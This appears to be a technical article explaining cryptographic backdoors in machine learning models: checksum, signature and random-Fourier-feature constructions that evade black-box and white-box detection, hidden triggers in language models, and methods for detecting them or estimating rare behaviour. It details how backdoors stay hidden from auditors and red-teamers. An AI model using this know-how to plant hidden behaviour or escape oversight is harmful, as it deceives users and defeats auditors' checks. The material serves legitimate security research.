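For a tester who chooses inputs adaptively, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function h. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and an input x is a trigger if h(x) < ε. The function comes from a family whose values on any m different inputs are uniform and independent, such as random polynomials of degree m − 1 over a finite field. Earlier answers then give no information about h at a new input. Each new query hits a trigger with probability ε, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. The resulting lower bound on the average error, again for the worst model in the class, is

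(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The factor 1 − mε is a lower bound on the probability that all m queries miss the trigger. When they all miss, the answers are identical to a safe model's, and the tester has to guess between two average losses that differ by about εL. A blind guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess is off by at least half the difference, which gives the factor of 1/4.

This bound shrinks with ε. For L = 1, ε = 0.001 and m = 125, it is about 0.0002. For ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, it is below 2⁻¹³⁰, and a tester who reports that there are no triggers will be almost exactly right. The hash scatters triggers without regard to what happens in deployment, so they appear there at the same average rate ε as in testing. A low ε becomes dangerous only if triggers are far more common in deployment than in testing, and Srivastava notes that this construction cannot produce such a gap. The proof also assumes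 that deployment draws on many more inputs than the tester can try. If the bank only ever received ten different applications, a tester who submitted those ten would know the loss exactly.

Srivastava creates the gap by giving the deployment side the trapdoor to a one-way function f, a secret that lets its holder invert f. Each input is a pair (x, π) of n-bit strings, and it is a trigger if f(π) = x. Testers who draw both strings at random hit a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor starts from x and computes a matching π, so every input is a trigger and δ = 1. Srivastava concludes that no polynomial-time tester can tell the safe model from the unsafe one with more than negligible advantage.

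The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute f in the forward direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. This is a strong condition, because one-way functions are normally public. Even with it, the proof has a gap. The RSA function, the best-known candidate for f, raises a number to a fixed power modulo the key, so it maps 1 to 1 under every key. A tester who submits the pair (1, 1) sets off the unsafe model without knowing anything about f. The trigger stays hidden mainly because f is secret, and a simpler secret would hide it better. If everyone in deployment appended a random n-bit password that testers did not have, ε would be 2⁻ⁿ and δ would be 1, with no hardness assumption.

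### Estimating the risk without a trigger

An auditor might try to estimate how likely a failure is without ever seeing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noting that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed language models answer billions a day. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and they extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the largest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

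The method works because harmful behaviour usually comes in degrees, and a request that almost elicits it makes it measurably more probable than a request that is nowhere near. A checksum has no such gradient, because an input that matches 127 of the 128 parities gets the same answer as one that matches none. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which fails once Snoogle's customers submit inputs containing the trigger.

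Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. One of its approaches searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs were. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs this search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu use a model's internal activations instead, working with small models and probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The checksum's probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, is about thirty orders of magnitude below the smallest of these.

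An auditor with access to the weights could estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without searching for inputs that cause it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if twenty features are active together. If each is active one time in a hundred, and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Similarly, an auditor who could identify a checksum's 128 parity conditions in the weights could multiply their probabilities to get 2⁻¹²⁸ without finding a trigger. When the center wrote the paper, its methods had not yet beaten search-based ones in experiments.

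Some trigger conditions are hard to analyse this way. Suppose a model misbehaves on inputs that satisfy a logical formula, and the formula is equally likely to have no solution or exactly one among N possible inputs. If no efficient algorithm can tell which, the sensible estimate of the chance that a random input triggers misbehaviour is 1/(2N) in both cases, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether a trigger exists. The Alignment Research Center concedes that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, but hopes for estimates good enough to catch deliberate misbehaviour, based on how the training process selected the model. The bank doesn't have that information if Snoogle ran the training. Even a perfect estimate for test inputs would give the bank little information about how the model behaves for customers who hold the key.

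### What the weights give away

An auditor who can read the weights of a network with a checksum backdoor can find the circuit that compares parities and recover the groups and v from it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a large enough set of triggers reveals the secret even without the weights.

Anyone with three triggers can make a fourth by setting each coordinate's sign bit to 1 if an odd number of the three have a 1 there, and to 0 otherwise. The parity of group i is then vᵢ + vᵢ + vᵢ modulo 2, which is vᵢ, so the new input passes the checksum. With about d sufficiently varied triggers, a customer can recover the groups and v by solving linear equations modulo 2, and can then alter any application as easily as Snoogle can. Replacing the checksum with a digital signature prevents customers from deriving new triggers from old ones.

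Snoogle can hide a trigger from readers of the weights by using a password and storing only its hash, as in the example with the one-way function f and the stored value c. This protects the password only if it is long and random, because someone who has c can test guesses on their own computer without running the model. At a billion guesses a second, they could try all 2⁴⁰ values of a 40-bit password in about 18 minutes. They would also soon guess an ordinary word or phrase. If nobody can invert the hash, a random 128-bit password would be as safe from this guessing as the checksum's secret is from queries.

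The lock is still visible, and a loan model without a backdoor does not need to hash part of its input and compare the result with a constant. As before, the bank can delete the lock or use it to screen applications. If the bank screens applications, the first customer to use the password reveals it to the bank.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy, Motwani and Schroeder de Witt used cryptography to hide backdoors in language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. According to Kaneko, they write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even an examiner with all the weights cannot efficiently produce an input that triggers it. Red-teaming, in which testers search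 for inputs that make a model misbehave, would then fail however closely the testers studied the weights.

Unelicitability is weaker than white-box undetectability because, as with the hash lock, an examiner may still be able to find the circuit and remove it. The guarantee also depends on a hardness assumption, since an examiner who could break the cryptography could compute a trigger.

Locks like these also require control over the finished weights, which Snoogle has. Kaneko proves that someone who can only slip wrongly labelled examples into the training data cannot install a trigger rule that is computationally hard to learn, because any training procedure that installed the rule from the labels would have learned it. Ordinary training cannot install the checksum either, because gradient-based methods fail on parities of many coordinates, even though linear algebra can recover them from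 examples.

Backdoors created by ordinary training can leave readable traces in a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. To find the phrase without running the suspect model, Khilar's method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) and compares this with the effect of harmless fine-tuning on the same base model. The comparison is needed because the raw measurements rank tokens in much the same order even for two unrelated harmless models, with a correlation of 0.78. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger every time.

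The method failed when the attacker trained the model specifically to keep this measurement low, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters and does not claim that the method works against the cryptographic constructions, in which the attacker writes the weights directly.

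## Backdoors triggered by digital signatures

A customer who collects enough triggers for the checksum backdoor can work out its secret and compete with Snoogle by making new ones. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. They prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that the triggers a customer has bought don't help them make new ones.

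### How a signature takes over the model

Snoogle trains an honest model h, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and generates a signing key and a matching verification key. The backdoored model h̃ treats its input, a string of d bits, as three parts:

- w, which contains almost all of the bits
- y, a single bit that encodes the desired answer
- σ, the n bits where a signature may appear

The backdoored model h̃ runs a signature verification routine alongside h. If σ is a valid signature on w and y together, h̃ outputs +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. Otherwise it outputs h(w, y, σ). The model contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key, which is the backdoor key.

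To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w as it is, sets y to 0, signs the two together and writes the signature into σ. The signature covers w, so a friend with a different account history can't reuse the signature from a cleaned profile. It also has to cover y, because otherwise a customer who had bought an approval could turn it into a refusal by flipping one bit, making a new trigger from an old one. The signed message leaves out the σ bits, because writing the signature into them would change the message.

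Snoogle has to write the verification routine directly into the model, as with the hash lock, because Kaneko's result shows that poisoned labels cannot install a rule this hard to learn.

### Why queries do not expose the backdoor

Suppose an examiner that can only query the model distinguishes h̃ from h with advantage ε. The two models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so the examiner sees no difference between them until it submits an input with one. It must therefore submit such an input with probability at least ε.

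A forger who knows only the verification key can use this examiner to forge a signature. The forger trains h, answers the examiner's queries with h, and runs the verification routine on each query. When a query passes, the forger stops and keeps the message and signature it contains. This is a forgery because nobody used the signing key, and it succeeds with probability at least ε. If polynomial-time parties can forge signatures only with negligible probability, ε must be negligible.

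The forger could also show the examiner the verification key and all the weights of h̃, so even someone who reads the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. Ordinary customers almost never trigger the backdoor by accident, since otherwise a forger could collect applications until one passed verification.

An examiner who hasn't seen the verification key is even less able to find a trigger. If some fixed input had more than a negligible chance of containing a valid signature under a randomly drawn key, a forger with that input built in could submit it every time, which would break the signature scheme. Each query therefore has a negligible chance of hitting a trigger, however much computing the examiner does between queries. As with the checksum, only the number of queries has to be limited, and the limit on computing power is needed only against people who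 have read the model.

### Why old triggers do not yield new ones

Suppose a customer has the complete model and many purchased triggers, and tries to make a new trigger. One way would be to find an input (w′, y′, σ′) that has a valid signature and differs from every trigger Snoogle has sold. If Snoogle never signed the message (w′, y′), the customer has forged a signature in the ordinary sense. If Snoogle did sign it, σ′ is a second valid signature on an old message, which the usual definition of a secure signature scheme does not rule out.

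Huang, Wong and Zhao (2007) explain in *Generic Transformation to Strongly Unforgeable Signatures* that most signature schemes are randomised and allow many signatures on the same message. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if nobody without the signing key can produce even a new signature on a message that has already been signed, and many published schemes are not. Suppose each signature in an otherwise secure scheme includes an extra bit that the verification routine ignores. Nobody without the key can sign a new message, but a customer who bought a backdoor trigger can flip that bit to get a second one. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues therefore requires strong unforgeability.

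The customer might instead find an ordinary adversarial example of h, which has nothing to do with signatures. The definition of non-replicability allows this, provided that someone who had bought no triggers could do almost as well. To prove that they could, Goldwasser and colleagues let this second person imitate Snoogle:

1. They generate a new pair of keys and put the new verification key into the model in place of Snoogle's.
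2. They run the customer's attack on the altered model and use the new signing key to supply any triggers it asks for. The attack proceeds as it would with Snoogle, because the new keys come from the same distribution as the old ones.
3. The attack ends with two nearby inputs that get different labels. Except with negligible probability, neither contains a valid signature under the new key or under Snoogle's, so both models treat them exactly as h does.

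The pair therefore also works on Snoogle's model. The last step requires that neither member of the pair be an old trigger. The first step requires finding the verification key in the model, which is easy here because nothing hides it. If Snoogle concealed the routine, non-replicability would need a different proof.

### Where the signatures come from

The assumption that one-way functions exist is enough for all of this. Naor and Yung built signatures from a special kind of hash function, and Rompel, in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, built those hash functions from any one-way function. The second step is intricate. Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, noted that nobody had published a complete proof of it and set out to provide one. Huang and colleagues credit Goldreich with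 the extension to strong unforgeability, and add that this construction is too inefficient to use. In practice, Snoogle would choose an efficient scheme and rely on the more specific assumption its security depends on.

Every secure signature scheme requires one-way functions. Key generation computes a verification key from random bits, so anyone who could find bits that produce a given verification key could rerun key generation on them and obtain a working signing key.

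### What the backdoor costs

Activating the backdoor changes at most n + 1 bits, n for the signature and one for y. For inputs made of zeros and ones, this is a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1). Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures. If the bank's model takes 12,800 figures from a customer's account history as input, Snoogle could use the lowest bit of 513 of them. It would change about half of those bits on average, and each affected figure would move by the smallest possible unit. Signatures in Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, are 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) and would take up the two lowest bits of most of the figures.

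The number of changed bits can be small compared with the size of the input. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from a course taught by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, puts it at n^ε for any ε > 0, where n now stands for the input size, or even at a power of log n. The second figure needs a stronger assumption than the first, because anyone can find a k-bit signature by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, and for such short signatures this takes only slightly more than polynomial time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) obtains signatures this short from one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

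The backdoor need not make a deep network any deeper. Snoogle can include in each signature a record of every step the verification algorithm would take. The network then only has to check that each step follows from the previous ones, and it can check all the steps at once. This takes a fixed number of layers c, so a network of depth d becomes one of depth max(c, d). The record makes the signature longer, so Snoogle has to change more of the input.

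Goldwasser and colleagues also give an example with a depth of only 4, based on a lattice signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert. The message m and the signature σ are strings of bits, and the signature is valid if

m · Aᵢ · σ = tᵢ (mod q) for every i,

where the matrices Aᵢ and the numbers tᵢ are part of the verification key. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. The second adds up these products with the weights given by Aᵢ, subtracts tᵢ, and applies a sine function that is close to zero exactly when the result is close to a multiple of q. The third layer tests whether each sine is small enough, and the fourth whether all of them are. The network accepts signatures that satisfy the equations only approximately, but this doesn't help a forger, because finding approximate solutions is also hard if worst-case lattice problems are. The routine is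 shallow but wide. With a thousand message bits and a thousand signature bits, the first layer needs a million units.

### What the weights show

The construction is not white-box undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that they do not try to hide the signature scheme from someone who reads the weights. They suggest that the lattice version would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove this. Sine units would also be unusual in most networks today. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe the verification logic as explicit in the weights and easy to discover by inspection.

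As with the hash lock, an auditor who finds the routine can delete it or use it to screen applications. With signatures, however, the bank could record every trigger it receives and still be unable to make a new one.

Choi and Wu point out that a bank could disable the backdoor without finding it, by overwriting the part of the input that holds the signature with zeros or random bits. This works if the bank knows which part that is and can do without the information in it. But Snoogle chooses where the signature goes, and could encode it in the plus and minus signs of the input's numbers, which the bank can hardly discard.

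The 2022 paper left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that obfuscating the verification routine, an obvious approach, does not work directly because the standard guarantee for obfuscation is too weak.

### Signatures that protect a classifier

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to keep attackers from finding adversarial examples before anyone used signatures to plant them. They start from a classifier with error rate α, for which an attacker can find a misclassified input close to a given one with a much higher probability β. They then change the task so that every genuine input comes with a signature. For example, a credit bureau might sign each customer's file. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who alters a file has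 to sign the altered version, which a polynomial-time attacker cannot do. The error rate under polynomial-time attacks therefore stays at α, up to a negligible difference. An attacker with unlimited time can search for a valid signature and still succeeds with probability at least β.

In this simple version, the classifier needs a verification key that it could not learn from examples, and only someone with the signing key can generate the examples. Garg and colleagues therefore draw a new key pair for each example and attach the verification key to the input. An attacker could try to replace this key with their own, so the input contains it in an error-correcting code, whose redundancy lets the classifier recover the original key even if the attacker changes a fixed fraction of the bits.

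Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs, have to give an answer and can't reject suspicious inputs. For these, Garg and colleagues construct an artificial task with two labels. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs labelled 0 carry copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to change a 1 into a 0, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed, and would have to forge a signature to change a 0 into a 1. Polynomial-time attackers almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited time succeeds on half of the inputs. The label is practically just whether the signature is valid, so the example proves that such tasks exist but offers little help with traffic signs. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the same protection is possible for natural tasks such as image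 classification.

Garg and colleagues also argue for a converse. Suppose that attackers with unlimited time do noticeably better than polynomial-time attackers against some classifier. The statement that a misclassified input exists near x can be written as a logical formula, and combining many such formulas gives one that almost certainly has a solution, although no efficient algorithm can find it. The formula contains the classifier's code, so the argument works only if polynomial-time attackers fail even when they can read that code. In the paper's formal game, attackers can only query the classifier. The checksum backdoor already creates such a gap in that setting without any hardness assumption, so the theorem as stated would prove that P ≠ NP. Even for attackers who read the code, they leave open whether such a gap implies that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function makes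 it possible to generate a hard problem together with its solution, and their method generates only the problem.

### Watermarks, access control and leaked copies

An owner can also use a signature backdoor to protect a model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the attack and three protective uses for image classifiers. They ran the verification routine as a separate program beside the network instead of building it into the weights.

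For the attack, they hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels, where people can't see them. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. The table shows their main results for the attack and the protective uses, as percentages.

| Use | Measurement | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
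|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Accuracy without / with a valid signature | 92.29 / 0.80 | 80.11 / 1.03 |
| Watermark | Match with the owner's labels, without / with valid signatures | 14 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| User authentication | Accuracy without / with a valid key | 9.91 / 92.26 | 0.09 / 80.11 |
| Leak tracing | Match with another user's labels (average) / the user's own labels | 10.04 / 100 | 0.10 / 100 |

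The attack slowed the model down. With Dilithium2 signatures and the smallest of three networks, extracting the hidden bits took up to 25.8 times longer than an ordinary classification. The black-box undetectability theorem covers only the model's answers, so a customer who timed them might notice the delay.

The watermark is meant for an owner who suspects that a rival service is running a stolen copy of their model. The owner assigns each image in a set a label computed from a secret key, then signs the images. An independent auditor submits the images with their signatures and checks whether the service returns the assigned labels. The experiment used 100 images. A model without the watermark would match each CIFAR-10 label about one time in ten, so it would match all 100 with probability around 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

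Ngo and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the model cannot detect the watermark, and they derive from strong unforgeability that nobody without the key can produce valid signatures. They also prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, assuming the verification program stays in place. But in their scenario the thief gets the model through malware or an insider, and a thief who has the files can delete that separate program. Goldwasser and colleagues' argument for backdoors that survive further training is different because it concerns routines inside the network. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark would not carry over to a new model that a rival trained on the watermarked model's answers.

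In user authentication, the model gives correct answers only to users with a valid key and useless answers to everyone else, which also makes the model harder to copy through queries. Ngo and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot authenticate because signatures are unforgeable, but they do not state a formal theorem. Their protocol requires users to send their signing key along with the images, and the system then signs one of the images for them. This gives up a main advantage of signatures, which is that users never have to share their signing key. Anyone who intercepts a request can reuse the key like a stolen password.

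To trace leaks, the owner gives each user a copy of the model with its own key and secret labels for a shared set of images. If a copy leaks, the owner tests which user's labels it matches. With 100 simulated users, every copy matched its own labels perfectly. Copies matched other users' labels about as often as chance would predict, and never more than 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 or 2% on ImageNet. Ngo and colleagues give no formal theorem for this protocol either, and a user can remove the identifying program before leaking the files. They acknowledge that all their protocols are limited to adversaries with black-box access, and leave versions that would withstand someone with the full model to future work.

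## Backdoors hidden in random Fourier features

The signature construction does not hide its backdoor from someone who reads the weights. To do that, Snoogle cannot add any part that an honest model would lack. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this for a learning method that begins by drawing a large table of random numbers. Snoogle draws the table from a slightly different distribution and then follows the method exactly.

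### Learning from random cosines

The method is random Fourier features, the 2007 algorithm of Rahimi and Recht. It builds a network with one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, it draws a vector gᵢ of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and a phase bᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1. The unit turns an input x into a number called a feature:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The algorithm never adjusts gᵢ or bᵢ. It trains only the output weights wᵢ, and the finished classifier is

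h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)),

where sgn now gives +1 or −1.

Each feature is a wave across the input space, with a random direction and frequency. Averaged over the random draw, the product φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) equals ½exp(−2π²‖x − x′‖²), which depends only on the distance between the two inputs, so nearby inputs get similar features and distant inputs get unrelated ones. With on the order of d log d features for a fixed accuracy, a linear classifier does nearly as well as much slower methods that compare every pair of training examples.

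### Gaussian data in thin layers

To hide a key in the vectors gᵢ, Goldwasser and colleagues use a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. The name is short for continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. Someone picks a secret direction u, a vector of length 1 in k dimensions, and publishes many pairs (y, z). Each y is a fresh Gaussian vector, and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

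where e is a small Gaussian error of size β and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. If γ⟨y, u⟩ + e is 7.31, for example, z is 0.31. The problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. Bruna and colleagues prove their hardness result for γ ≥ 2√k and for errors as small as one over any polynomial in k.

Snoogle needs vectors without the extra number z, which it can get by keeping only those y for which z is very close to 1/2. Along the secret direction u, these vectors concentrate in thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. With k = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.01, they are 0.05 apart and 0.0005 thick, and about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. In all directions perpendicular to u, the data are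 perfectly Gaussian. If someone projects the data onto a direction slightly different from u, the layers overlap and blur into an ordinary bell curve.

### How the key reverses every feature

Snoogle's backdoor key is the vector s = γu. For each gᵢ drawn from the layers, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is a whole number plus one half, up to a tiny error. Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding s to the input.

Take a single feature and write t for ⟨g, x⟩ + b. Adding s to x adds ⟨g, s⟩ to t. The whole-number part makes no difference, because the cosine repeats after each full period, and the remaining half period reverses its sign:

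cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = cos(2πt + π) = −cos(2πt).

If t is 0.1, the feature is 0.809. Adding ⟨g, s⟩ = 7.5 changes t to 7.6 and the feature to −0.809. If a small error makes ⟨g, s⟩ 7.501 instead, the feature becomes −0.805.

The same shift reverses the sign of all m features, so their weighted sum changes sign and the loan decision flips. The network contains no code that checks for a trigger, and Snoogle doesn't need to know the trained output weights.

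The small errors could still matter for an application whose sum is close to zero. If every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ lies within τ of a half-integer and the squares of the output weights add up to 1, the new sum differs from the negative of the old one by at most 2πτ√m. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum's absolute value is always at least one over some polynomial in m, and they choose τ small enough that the sign still flips. Inputs that violate the assumption lie very close to the decision boundary, where standard methods for finding adversarial examples would change their classification anyway.

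A key that changed all of a customer's figures would be conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore put the layers into only k of the d coordinates, chosen at random, fill the rest of each gᵢ with ordinary Gaussian numbers, and set the key to zero there. k can be d^(1/c) for any constant c. With the bank's 12,800 figures and c = 2, the key changes 113 of them and has length 2√113, or about 21.

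A larger c makes the key sparser but weakens the guarantee at any fixed size, because the proof relies on lattice problems in k dimensions. With c = 4, the key would change only about 11 figures, and a laptop can easily solve lattice problems in 11 dimensions.

### From a detector to short lattice vectors

The Sunglass Lemma shows that an efficient test that could tell Snoogle's trained networks from honest ones could also be used to tell layered tables of vectors from Gaussian ones, with the same advantage. The lemma applies to the training step because Snoogle does not use the key after drawing the vectors.

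A test that distinguishes tables of Gaussian d-dimensional vectors from tables of layered ones can also be used for k-dimensional vectors. The user picks k of the d positions at random, puts the entries of each k-dimensional vector there, and fills the other positions with Gaussian numbers. The resulting d-dimensional vectors are Gaussian if the original vectors were Gaussian, and layered if they were layered.

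A test for layered vectors can also solve CLWE. To apply it, one keeps only the pairs (y, z) with z close to 1/2, then discards z. If z is independent of y, the remaining vectors are still Gaussian; otherwise they are layered. Bruna and colleagues show that selecting with a window of width δ keeps at least a fraction δ/4 of the pairs, so polynomially many pairs are enough.

CLWE involves many samples with the same secret, so the proof still works if Snoogle puts one key into every model it sells. The general argument about independent copies does not cover this case.

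The main theorem of Bruna and colleagues connects CLWE to lattices. Every lattice L has a dual lattice, made up of the points whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Suppose someone has a point p that lies near a dual lattice point v, and wants to find the unknown offset w = p − v. They take a random point y of L and compute ⟨y, p⟩. This equals ⟨y, v⟩ + ⟨y, w⟩, and the first term is a whole number, so

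⟨y, p⟩ = ⟨y, w⟩ (mod 1).

They now know ⟨y, w⟩ modulo 1 without knowing w. Adding Gaussian noise to hide the grid structure of y turns this into a CLWE sample whose secret direction is that of w. An algorithm that finds the secret in CLWE would therefore find w. Bruna and colleagues show that an algorithm that only detects the pattern is enough, because its success rate indicates whether a guess at w is getting closer.

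A quantum procedure due to Regev uses the ability to find such offsets to generate shorter random points of L. With these shorter points, the CLWE algorithm can find larger offsets, which yield still shorter points. When γ is 2√k, each round halves the typical length of the points. The process starts from very long lattice points, which are easy to generate, and after polynomially many rounds it produces vectors within a factor of roughly k/β of the shortest possible.

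Because of the quantum step, this theorem turns a backdoor detector only into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) avoid the quantum step. They start from learning with errors (LWE), the older problem on which much lattice cryptography relies, whose samples consist of whole numbers modulo some q. They reduce LWE to CLWE and combine this with a known non-quantum reduction from lattice problems to LWE. However, this bases the hardness of CLWE in k dimensions on lattice problems in only about √k dimensions, so k = 10,000 corresponds to lattices of dimension 100.

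Gupte and colleagues also show that if no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE, CLWE remains hard even when γ is much smaller than 2√k, growing only as k^δ for any constant δ > 0. No algorithm known in April 2026 contradicted the even stronger assumption that LWE takes nearly exponential time, according to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026).

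### Why averages miss the layers

Some backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which look for a direction in which data vary more or less than they should. Such a detector could compute the variance of the vectors gᵢ in every direction, but the layers are so close together that they hardly affect it. Bruna and colleagues calculate that the effect shrinks exponentially in γ². For k = 100 and γ = 20, it is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, whereas chance alone moves a variance measured from 1,200 vectors by about 4%.

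This test would work if the layers were further apart. When γ grows more slowly than √k, Bruna and colleagues detect the pattern with a number of samples exponential in γ², which is less than exponential in k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) argues that, for a fixed error of 0.001, a running time with an exponent of about γ² is close to the best possible if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe. A shorter key puts the layers further apart, so Snoogle can't make the key arbitrarily short.

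An auditor who knew s could detect the backdoor by averaging cos(2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩) over the vectors gᵢ. The average is almost −1 for Snoogle's vectors and almost 0 for honest ones. But the auditor doesn't know s and has to guess it. In the example with k = 100 and γ = 20, a guess that has the right length but is one degree off gives an average of about −0.09. A guess that is two degrees off gives about −0.00007, which is far too small to notice. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁷⁰ lies within a degree of the right one.

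Bruna and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about statistical-query algorithms, which can obtain the average of any function of the data, up to some tolerance, but have no access to individual samples. There are exponentially many directions that differ substantially from one another, and the patterns for any two are almost uncorrelated, so one query can rule out only a tiny share of the candidates. When γ is at least on the order of √k, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. The theorem requires no hardness assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use the exact values of individual samples.

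### Why the layers need some thickness

Such algorithms can find the secret if the layers have no thickness, meaning that β is zero and every z is exactly γ⟨y, u⟩ modulo 1. If the auditor knew the whole number that "mod 1" had removed from each sample, they could find u just by solving linear equations.

Bruna and colleagues avoid needing the missing whole numbers by using LLL, an algorithm that Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982 for finding fairly short vectors in lattices. LLL finds whole numbers c₁, c₂, … that make the combination Y = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … almost zero. Then γ⟨Y, u⟩ is also almost zero, so reducing it modulo 1 to lie between −1/2 and 1/2 leaves it unchanged. It therefore equals the same combination of the zᵢ, reduced in the same way. This gives one exact linear equation for u, and enough equations determine it.

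The multipliers cᵢ are extremely large and also multiply any errors in the zᵢ, so errors of ordinary size make the resulting equation meaningless.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) determines more precisely how much noise this approach can tolerate. Its LLL-based method recovers the secret in d dimensions from only d + 1 samples, provided the errors are smaller than roughly exp(−d³). If the errors are one over a polynomial in d, the problem is as hard as the worst-case lattice problems. Snoogle can easily use errors this large, because they can still be small enough to keep the features flipping.

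An auditor who reads a network's weights sees the vectors gᵢ but not the zᵢ. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows that LLL works without the zᵢ, again using d + 1 samples. A random-features network usually has more than d + 1 features, so if Snoogle made every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ an exact half-integer, the auditor could compute the key from the weights.

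Zadik and colleagues' method solves a closely related noiseless problem with far fewer samples than lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms had suggested any efficient algorithm would need. Bruna and colleagues' statistical-query theorem is a bound of this kind, so it is weaker evidence that the backdoor is hidden than the reduction from lattice problems, which covers every polynomial-time algorithm.

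### Only the random coins are dishonest

Snoogle doesn't need to alter any training examples, so inspecting the data won't reveal the backdoor. It also runs the prescribed training algorithm without changes. The backdoor still works if the bank chooses how to train the output weights, even with a method that guarantees robustness to small changes in the features, as long as the margin assumption holds.

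The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle could provide a valid proof even for a backdoored model. The proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from. The bank could, for instance, supply them itself. Showing the bank the numbers after training doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from Gaussian ones.

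In this respect, the attack resembles the suspected one on Dual EC, where the weakness lay in the source of randomness and every program that used it could be written without any malicious code. Snoogle's customers could keep running the same software, since a compromised random number generator would be enough for the attack.

### A working version and its limits

Goldwasser and colleagues did not implement the construction, but Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did, using standard scientific software, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test used 64 input coordinates, a key with 10 non-zero entries and 1,200 features. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

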